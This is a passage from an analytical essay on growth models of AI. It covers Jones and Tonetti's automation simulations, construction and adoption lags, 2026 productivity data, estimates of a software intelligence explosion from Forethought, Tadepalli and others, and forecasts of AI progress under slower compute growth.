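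They call their measure of automation heroic, and it is the weakest part of the analysis. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1 points and the historical argument would largely fail. A language model's estimate of how farmers and car makers worked in 1957 may well be wrong by that much. The result is less sensitive to σ. With a σ of 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 still eliminates at least 57 percent of productivity growth.

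### Simulating the next century

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop like those in the previous section. Output funds research, research improves machines, and machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. They set λ to 1 and β to 3 in the idea production function and assume that population grows by 1 percent a year.

The model has two calibrations, one slow and one fast. In the slow one, AI continues the automation seen in private business since 1950. In the fast one, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines in every industry improve as quickly as machines in the computer industry have. Each calibration has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last human tasks.

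| Last human tasks | Long-run growth, slow calibration | Long-run growth, fast calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do everything (full automation) | Explosive | Explosive |
| Human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it (baseline) | 19% a year | Explosive |
| People always do 3% of tasks (partial automation) | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year |

Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year. If automation is only partial, growth in their model eventually slows to that rate.

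In the slow calibration, all three versions follow almost the same path for the next 75 years, even though their long-run outcomes differ greatly. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, income per person is 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be with steady 2 percent growth, 15 percent higher in 2060, and 38 percent higher in 2080. By 2080, annual growth has risen to about 3 percent. Knowing whether machines will eventually do the last 3 percent of tasks would therefore barely improve a forecast for 2060.

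Successive drafts of the paper happen to show the same thing. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, feedback was strong enough for growth to explode even in the baseline. By March, they had revised the calibration, and the baseline had a steady state with growth of 19 percent a year. Although the long-run prediction changed completely, the gain for 2040 fell only from 4 to 3 percent, and the gain for 2060 from 19 to 13 percent. They issued another version in November, but the figures here come from the March draft unless otherwise stated. The claim that full automation leads to infinite income only after about two centuries also dates from the January draft. It appears in a seminar summary by Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, and applies only to the slow calibration.

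The reason the 19 percent steady state is so remote lies in the strength of the loop. In the March calibration, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output and research spending by enough to produce another 0.95 percent. Long-run growth per person is

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19%

where the 1 percent is population growth. A slightly weaker loop of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and one of 0.97 would give 32 percent. Nobody can measure the strength of such a loop to two decimal places, so the steady-state growth rate is close to meaningless as a forecast. The speed of approach is better determined. If capital adjusts quickly, the earlier rule that v equals λn still holds, with n as population growth. This gives 1 percent a year and a half-life of 69 years, whatever the strength of the loop.

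In the fast calibration, a 1 percent improvement leads to a further 2.06 percent, so growth explodes, but this still takes time. In the May slides, growth is 4.7 percent at the start of the simulation in 2020, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. Income in 2040 is 3.2 times its old trend, and by 2050 it is 23.5 times. In the March draft, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. US growth in the 2020s has been far below 4.7 percent, so these dates are best read as years after a break with past growth, and that break had not shown up in output by 2026.

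Jones and Tonetti regard the two calibrations as extremes and expect an outcome in between. They describe the simulations as inherently speculative. The results for 2040 range from 4 percent above trend to more than three times the trend, and the paper gives little basis for choosing a point within that range.

### Is the model too cautious?

Critics argue that the model leaves out what is new about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to the January draft, points out that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Research in the model improves all tasks together, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was holding up production. The model also has no digital workers, AI labour that investors could expand much faster than the human population. And it has a single stock of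 ideas, so progress in AI cannot build on itself separately from progress in everything else.

The last omission accounts for much of the delay. On an explosive path, the time to infinity is 1/(ε × initial growth rate), as the previous section explained, where ε is the excess of feedback over diminishing returns. In the fast calibration, ε is about 3.2 and the stock of ideas initially grows by 1 percent a year, which gives about 31 years, not far from the simulated 40. If a loop of the same strength ran at the pace of AI software, with β at 1 and efficiency tripling every year, the formula would give less than a year. That isn't a realistic forecast for a whole economy, but it shows that Jones and Tonetti's explosion is slow partly because they start from the slow growth of ideas in general, and only partly because of weak links.

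Bayesian Investor focuses on how soon machines will take over the remaining work. He expects robots that can do general labour about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, though he also expects new bottlenecks after 2030, such as energy. The industry data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. He also observes that the model would probably produce results similar to his if it used his assumptions. The dispute is therefore about how fast automation will proceed, which makes it easier to settle than it looks. But his date for robots is bold, and he gives little evidence that factories could build enough of them by then to matter.

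A simple version of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' argument that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks follows from the one-sector research model. Suppose every 1 percent improvement in AI lets it take over κ percent of the research tasks that people still do, and AI is so plentiful that only the human tasks limit research. Concentrating the same researchers on fewer tasks then raises effective research input by κ/(1 − σ) percent. Progress keeps accelerating if

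λκ/(1 − σ) > β

With λ and β at 1 and σ at 0.3, κ has to be above 0.7. If software efficiency triples every year, AI would then have to halve the set of remaining human research tasks about every 11 months. In Jones and Tonetti's data, even the computer industry took about 17 years to do that. Raising σ to 0.5 only lowers the threshold for κ to 0.5. Estimates of the speed of automation could be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction, so that speed deserves much more attention than σ.

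A further possibility is a problem for both sides. The remaining tasks are the ones that have proved hardest to automate, so past success with easier tasks may be a poor guide to progress on them. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after several of them completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005.

### The time it takes to build

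Even AI that could do every task would need chips, electricity and robots. Epoch AI's simulation model *GATE* (2025) includes this constraint. In the model, investment buys computing power and research, computing power determines how many tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. Users set the main parameters, so the model gives a range of paths rather than one forecast.

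In GATE, adjustment costs slow construction by making rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. Suppose the cost of an additional data centre rises by 2 percent for every percentage point by which the total stock grows in a year. If a data centre is worth 1.5 times its normal cost, investors expand the stock by 25 percent a year, because beyond that another one would cost more than it is worth. If it is worth three times its normal cost, they double the stock in a year. Adjustment costs therefore have their largest effect just after a breakthrough. They almost vanish once the stock grows at an ordinary pace, so they strongly affect how soon the economy reaches its steady state but have little effect on the steady state itself.

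By default, GATE assumes a planner who knows how AI will develop and invests for everyone's benefit. Real investors have doubts, and Epoch AI offers an optional setting in which uncertainty about automation reduces investment. GATE also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, and it models only two extremes for displaced workers, in which either all of them move smoothly to other tasks or none of them ever work again. The default is a better guide to how fast a confident, well-coordinated society would build than to how fast ours will.

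Construction times vary a lot. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got the first part of its Colossus data centre running in 122 days, inside an existing factory building. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production at the end of 2024. New power lines can take even longer. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. The buildout would take those eight years even with a larger share of the economy devoted to it than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

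Delays of two or three years hardly matter when an economy grows slowly, but they matter a great deal when it grows fast. The table shows how quickly an industrial base would double in size if machines did all the work, including building more machines. As in Jones and Tonetti's starting point, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time if new plants work at once | Doubling time if plants take two years to build |
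|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 years | 27 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 100% | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |

At today's reinvestment rate of about 20 percent, the two-year delay lowers annual growth from 3 to 2.6 percent. If everything is reinvested, the delay lowers annual growth from 35 to 21 percent. Ord's objection that each round of AI improvement takes time also applies to factories, probably with more force.

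These doubling times are rough. They would be shorter if robots worked around the clock or better designs produced more from each dollar of capital. They would be longer if an industrial base that has to dig its own mines and build its own power stations needed more capital per unit of output than today's economy does, which it might. Consumption would also lengthen them, since no society would reinvest all its output. Doubling every few years would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. Construction delays can therefore explain a lag of several years between AI capability and an industrial boom, but not a lag of 75 years.

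### The time it takes to adopt

Firms also have to work out how to use a new technology. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that when a technology spreads throughout an economy, usually its capabilities improve and its costs fall first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity rises measurably only after that.

Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform American factories and cities, according to Conversable Economist's account of Jones's work. Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when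 they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the factory around the flow of work instead of around a drive shaft. Many owners waited to make this change until the old building wore out.

There are two reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Anyone with an internet connection can use it, so users need less new equipment, and it may help firms reorganise. But hospitals, courts and schools will still have to change their rules and responsibilities, even if the software is cheap.

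Reorganisation can make productivity fall before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm might move 5 of its 100 workers from making products to redesigning its processes around AI. Its output then falls by 5 percent while its payroll stays the same. National statistics mostly leave out the value of the new processes, so the firm appears to have become less productive. The investment is still worthwhile if the redesign takes two years and then raises output to 15 percent above its original level.

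The same pattern can hide a successful technology's gains in national data. Suppose a tenth of all firms start such a redesign each year. Total output is 1 percent below its old path in the second year, 0.5 percent above it in the third, and 3.5 percent above it in the fifth. It reaches the full 15 percent gain in the twelfth year. This delay can occur without any bottleneck or limit on what AI can do.

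In an interview in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, divides American firms into three groups. Some have hired people to explore AI but have seen little benefit so far, most have barely started, and perhaps a tenth have found ways to become much more productive. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, and rejects forecasts of 10 percent.

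Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are more bullish about AI but reach a similar view. They think the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that it will affect GDP only with "long and variable lags". Over the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline. Twelve years of growth at 4.5 percent would leave the economy about a third larger than growth at 2 percent would. That gain is well above the one in Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration and well below the one in their fast calibration.

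### What the data for 2026 can distinguish

AI has so far affected US output mainly through spending on construction and equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the accompanying rise in share prices. These figures cover only the effects of extra demand. He also believes that AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

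A year earlier, Furman had calculated that annualised growth in early 2025 would have been only 0.1 percent without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation simply removes the investment from the accounts, which overstates its contribution for two reasons. The United States imports most of the equipment, and imports do not add to its GDP. Without the boom, interest rates would also have been lower and people would have built more of other things, such as houses. Furman's later estimate allows for both, so it is the better guide to what AI has added.

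Evidence is mixed on whether AI has begun to raise productivity growth. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the optimistic view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. But Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that labour productivity rose by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity rose by 0.07 percent after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. A harvest phase should raise both measures,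 so the sceptics have the stronger case for now.

The data so far fit a slow model well, but they would also fit a fast model with a delay. In Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration, income should be only a few tenths of a percent above trend after six years. Furman estimates that AI has added about 0.5 percent to productivity in total since 2019. If that contribution doubled every year from 2026, it would be 1 percent in 2027 and 2 percent in 2028. Ordinary fluctuations and revisions to the statistics could still hide gains of that size. By 2030 the contribution would be 8 percent, compared with about 1 percent in the slow calibration.

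Small effects in 2026 are strong evidence only against models in which output responds to AI capability almost immediately. GDP figures may not distinguish between the other models until close to the end of the decade. The share of tasks that firms have handed over to AI is likely to be informative sooner, because the slow and fast models predict different shares from the start. Jones warns that weak links could bring AI's risks forward even as they delay its benefits.

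## How much can AI software improve before its long-run behaviour shows?

AI research can speed up long before GDP does, because better AI software directly helps develop still better software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It focuses on a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the stock of computing power stays fixed. Progress then accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and fades if r is below 1. But software may have to improve a great deal before anyone can tell which is happening.

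### Why r decides the long run

If AI does all the research, f is 1, and the earlier formula for the growth of software efficiency, A, with compute fixed at C, becomes

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Software that is 1 percent better supplies 1 percent more research labour, which raises growth by λ percent. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers growth by β percent. Growth therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1. It falls if r is below 1 and stays constant only if r is exactly 1.

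Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 1 and software again starts growing at 110 percent a year. With r at 1.2, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take just over four and a half years in total. With r at 0.8, the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes 15 percent longer than the last.

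| Years since the start | Improvement if r = 0.8 | Improvement if r = 1 | Improvement if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 2 | 6-fold | 9-fold | 18-fold |
| 3 | 13-fold | 27-fold | 220-fold |
| 4 | 23-fold | 81-fold | 40,000-fold |
| Just over 4.5 | 32-fold | 148-fold | no limit |

For the first year or two, nobody could reliably tell these cases apart. Published estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task range from well under twofold to more than sevenfold a year, so the difference between 2.7 and 3.5 is much smaller than the measurement error.

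Growth in the fading case approaches a steady state of zero, but it has no constant half-life. It takes 4.5 years to halve, another 9 to halve again, and another 18 to halve a third time. These times also depend on β. If β were 0.25 instead of 1, the case with r = 1.2 would take 18 years to diverge.

### Progress can fade and still be transformative

In the table, automation does not change the pace of research at the start. Software on the fading path therefore ends up 32 times better, compared with 148 times if it kept tripling every year, as it has recently. But replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI systems would probably raise the pace at once.

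If the pace of software progress rose eightfold and r were 0.8, software would improve 160-fold in the first year, which is more than four and a half years of progress at the old pace. By the end of that year, the growth rate would have fallen by almost two thirds from its peak. It would return to the old pace at the end of the fourth year, after a 33,000-fold improvement. The process would therefore be transformative even though it would eventually fizzle out.

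### How large might the jump be?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates the initial jump and what follows. Earlier in 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson had argued that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate, but they did not estimate how large an explosion would be.

In the newer paper, full automation means that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher at an AI company. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. Forethought expects software progress to speed up far less, by a factor of between 2 and 32 with a median of 8, partly because researchers also need compute for experiments, which stays fixed, and partly because some work is duplicated. In a simple version of its model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold,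 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of 15.

Survey answers from five AI researchers implied a speed-up of about 10 times when they estimated the total directly, and 28 times when they estimated each source separately. Forethought chose a lower median partly because less capable AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

The estimate of r starts from data on computer vision and changes considerably along the way:

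| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software advances to 2030 | 1.2 |

The evidence for these adjustments varies in quality. Two of them alone lower r from 3 to 1.2. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which implies a roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

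Software cannot improve forever, so r in the model falls steadily to zero as software approaches a limit. Forethought puts this limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system, where one order of magnitude is a tenfold gain in training efficiency. With r starting at 1.2 and a limit 11 orders away, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after about a 70-fold gain. The pace of progress peaks less than a third above its starting level, so in this typical case most of the speed comes from the initial jump.

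### What the simulations add

Forethought repeatedly drew values for the initial speed-up, the distance to the limit, the degree of duplication and r, and simulated the path that each set of values produced. The table gives the share of simulations in which a given amount of progress happened within a year or within four months.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
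|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These years count all recent AI progress, only half of which Forethought attributes to software. For software alone to produce three years of progress, it therefore has to advance as much as it recently did in six years. A constant sixfold speed-up would achieve that in one year.

This makes it possible to check how much the feedback loop contributes. Forethought's assumed range for the initial speed-up implies a 60 percent chance that it is at least sixfold and a 17 percent chance that it is at least twentyfold. These figures nearly match the simulated results for one year, so acceleration and fading must roughly cancel out over that period. The one-year forecasts therefore depend mostly on a guess about the initial speed-up. But over four months, constant speed-ups would give only 21 percent and zero, so the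 higher simulated figures depend on acceleration.

Two variants of the model gave similar chances of three years of progress in one year. Allowing time to retrain models from scratch barely changed the results. When automation arrived gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, but Forethought also assumed a higher r and more distant limits in that variant.

The main objection is that many of the inputs are guesses, most clearly the limit on software. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, then lists ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do. For fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, it guesses a factor of 3 to 30 and gives no reason why the factor could not be 3,000. The upper guesses on the list multiply to 14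 orders of magnitude, which Forethought cuts to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap.

Forethought calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in its specific numbers. Its broader finding, that progress could be several times faster for a year without continuing to accelerate, is easier to accept because it depends much less on where the limits are.

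### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of counting AI labour in copies is that it implies enough first-year students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

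With compute and the number of human researchers fixed, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit research. If only capability improves, the same compute has to be spread over more and more tasks. Each therefore has its own value of r, and both values must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns to software research by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks, 92 percent a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 86 percent. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Other published estimates of returns to software research, including Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, mostly centre between 0.8 and 4.

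Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of METR's task lengths, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. After removing the effect of growing compute from the trend, he estimates a capability r of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

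Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it is only the share of simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which it is in 80 percent of simulations. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

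His explosion condition describes what happens after enough progress, but not how soon. If λ is 1, efficiency initially grows by 92 percent a year, and its r of 1.07 applies from the start, the model diverges after about 17 years. With r at 0.93, the growth rate would instead halve after 14 years. After two years, efficiency would have improved 7.1-fold in the exploding case and 5.6-fold in the fading one. When the estimate of r is this close to 1, which side it falls on matters little for planning over a few years.

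Dividing the two growth rates is also valid only if research has settled onto a balanced path, which is more plausible for AI laboratories than for a national economy. With laboratory staff growing by 86 percent a year, the rule v = λn gives a half-life of about ten months if λ is 1. However, Tadepalli combines staff growth measured mostly since late 2022 with some efficiency estimates that go back to 2012. If laboratories grew more slowly earlier, the calculation understates r.

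One of his four sources implies a much lower r, near 0.1 if used alone. It counts only algorithmic gains that do not depend on the scale of computing, and finds that these improved efficiency by 9 percent a year, against 92 to 117 percent in the other three. An r of 0.1 is probably too low even with fixed compute, since a laboratory with large machines could still discover methods that work only on large machines. But it shows how much the estimate depends on what happens to algorithmic progress when compute stops growing.

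### How much does each gain in capability help research?

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback more directly, by asking how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. They estimate the return to research at 1, so acceleration requires those seven points to more than triple research effort, an increase of more than about 15 percent per point.

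Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The estimate is the compounded gain per point that gives a fourfold increase over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

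Estimates also differ on how much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up overall AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through such gains would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate, and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough.

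The feedback matters even below the threshold. At 9 percent, against a threshold of 15 percent, each 1 percent improvement in software leads to roughly another 0.6 percent. This is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, but if staff and compute kept growing as before, software progress would eventually be about two and a half times as fast as without help from AI.

The gain per point could also have risen recently, which an average over all 16 points would not show. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, each of those four points would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

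On the other hand, crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary spurt. If two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can never more than double, however little compute that process comes to need. AI might also become much better at easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, without improving as much in the abilities that matter most to the rest of the economy.

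### How much AI research is automated now?

People still lead most AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, 2026) divides Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time spent on each. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

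METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, unreleased models' test scores and interviews with staff. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than making major advances alone.

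This is good evidence that the feedback loop already matters, but one can infer little about r from a doubling in pace. The pace could double when AI takes over routine work and then stay there, or it could keep rising. To distinguish the two, researchers need to measure both the pace and the share of tasks that AI does repeatedly over time. Safety research may not keep up in either case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement.

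### The time each round takes

Ord objects that each round of improvement takes time. With this delay, growth in the accelerating case is slower and never reaches infinity, though it keeps accelerating. Take the earlier example with r at 1.2, but let AI researchers benefit from better software only once every six months. After two years, software has improved 7-fold instead of 18-fold. At four and a half years, when the continuous model is about to diverge, the improvement is 270-fold, and by the end of the sixth year it is about 7,900-fold.

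A singularity could still occur if the rounds became shorter fast enough, though Ord doubts that this will happen. The size of the improvement in each round hardly matters. If the rounds take one year, then half a year, then a third of a year, their total length grows without limit, so even enormous gains in every round cannot produce a singularity. If each round takes half as long as the last, adding the same fixed amount to AI's ability each time is enough to produce one.

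Ord thinks a more plausible path has several stages. Progress begins at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers. Growth then speeds up as AI takes over their work and shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth may settle at a much faster exponential rate, which an observer could easily mistake for a steady state. Progress would then slow as software neared its limits.

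This also weakens any forecast that relies on measuring r over a few years. A value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but Ord points out that returns over a finite period cannot show whether one will happen, because returns may change later. He adds that the choice of measure can mislead. An AI system with an infinite METR time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

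The danger does not depend on acceleration either. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

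## What happens to AI progress if compute growth slows or stops?

Steady-state reasoning should work better for AI research than for almost anything else economists model. A research system approaches its steady state once old work is a small part of the total, and AI companies have roughly tripled their computing power every year. At that pace, about two thirds of all the computation ever used for AI research was used in the past twelve months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relied on steady-state reasoning to conclude that if compute growth slowed, progress in AI capabilities would slow in the same proportion.

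### Capability growth in proportion to compute growth

Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that it depends on effective compute, meaning the computation used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. They also assume that A follows the idea production function, with the compute that a company spends on experiments as the only research input. On the balanced path, A then grows r times as fast as experimental compute, so

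growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 percent more training compute, with algorithms unchanged. If a company splits its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both terms in the brackets rise and fall with its total compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

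The model includes no researchers, human or AI. Better AI therefore cannot speed up the search for algorithms, and the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Whitfill and his co-authors acknowledge this and accept that their result would hold only until such an explosion began.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued while compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45 percent, rather than the 50 percent in the compute-only model. The difference is larger if compute stops growing altogether. With the appendix's parameter values, progress would then settle at about a sixth of its old pace, whereas in the compute-only model it would gradually stop.

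The evidence for proportionality is thin. Both quantities grew exponentially for six years, so the data would look the same whether or not one caused the other. As a further check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only training compute varies. A single value of γ explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95 percent after they adjusted for some models' inefficient balance of size and training data. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 percent.

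However, the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. Accounting for this flattening increases the forecast delay to a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. The comparison also tests only half of the model, the effect of more training compute when algorithms stay the same. It doesn't test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI reaches any given task length later at 80 percent than at 50, so more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow period.

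### Half-lives for AI laboratories

All these results use the balanced growth path. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the transition can be ignored because compute is growing so quickly that the half-life is "on the order of months". We can check this with the rule v = λn.

| Growth of compute | Half-life if λ = 1 | Half-life if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 5 months | 13 months |
| 3-fold a year | 8 months | 19 months |
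| 2-fold a year | 12 months | 30 months |
| 1.3-fold a year | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |

The lower value of λ matches an assumption in the AI Futures Model, described below, that a tenfold increase in experimental compute raises research effort only about 2.5-fold. By 2025, OpenAI's compute had grown at a fairly steady rate for seven years. Even at the lower λ, that is more than four half-lives, long enough to close over 90 percent of any initial gap. The steady-state formula is therefore good enough for the years up to 2025.

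However, the forecast covers the years after compute growth slows, and slower growth lengthens the half-life. According to a footnote in the paper, the half-life would be "slightly longer". That is fair if growth falls from threefold to twofold a year, since the half-life then rises from 8 months to 12 at a λ of 1. If growth falls to 1.3-fold a year, the half-life more than quadruples.

The next table shows the pace of algorithmic progress after two such changes, with λ and β both set to 1. In each case, compute had been tripling every year and the system was on its balanced path before the change.

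| Years after the change | Compute growth slows to 1.3-fold a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of old pace | 100% of old pace |
| 1 | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% |
| 5 | 30% | 15% |
| 10 | 25% | 8% |
| Long run | 24% | 0 |

In the first case, the pace of algorithmic progress halves in 1.4 years and eventually settles at 24 percent of its original level. The steady-state formula implies that the entire drop would happen on the first day.

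In the second case, the rate of progress falls toward zero without a fixed half-life, as it does in a fading software explosion. The rate halves in 11 months, then takes another 22 months to halve again. After a few years, it is roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the time since compute stopped growing.

If λ and β were both 0.4, r would still be 1 and both columns would have the same long-run values, but everything would take 2.5 times as long.

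### How much the steady-state formula overstates the delay

Algorithms provide about half of the growth in effective compute when r is 1, so their slow adjustment can change the predicted dates considerably. Suppose compute growth drops from threefold to 1.3-fold a year before AI reaches a milestone. The table measures the remaining distance by how long AI would have taken to cover it at the old pace.

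| Distance at the old pace | Time needed, steady-state formula | Time needed, including the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 1 year | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 8.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 4 years | 16.7 years | 14.1 years |

The formula predicts progress that is about a fifth too slow for the most distant milestone, and it is off by a factor of two for the nearest. In the one-year case, it predicts a delay of 3.2 years, while the model's own equations imply 1.4 years.

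The one-month forecast falls in the range where the transition matters. If growth slows in 2028 and a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2033, progress that would have taken about one year takes about five. This comparison is rough because the dates are rounded to whole years. Including the transition might remove around half of the four-year delay. Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Diminishing returns to training compute would lengthen the delay, as the flattening in the two model families suggests. The theory also omits the time it takes to train and release a model using new compute.

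Convergence is faster here than in any national economy, but steady-state reasoning still works only for mild slowdowns or distant milestones. A sharp slowdown, the case people most want to know about, makes the transition long.

### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or in 2029

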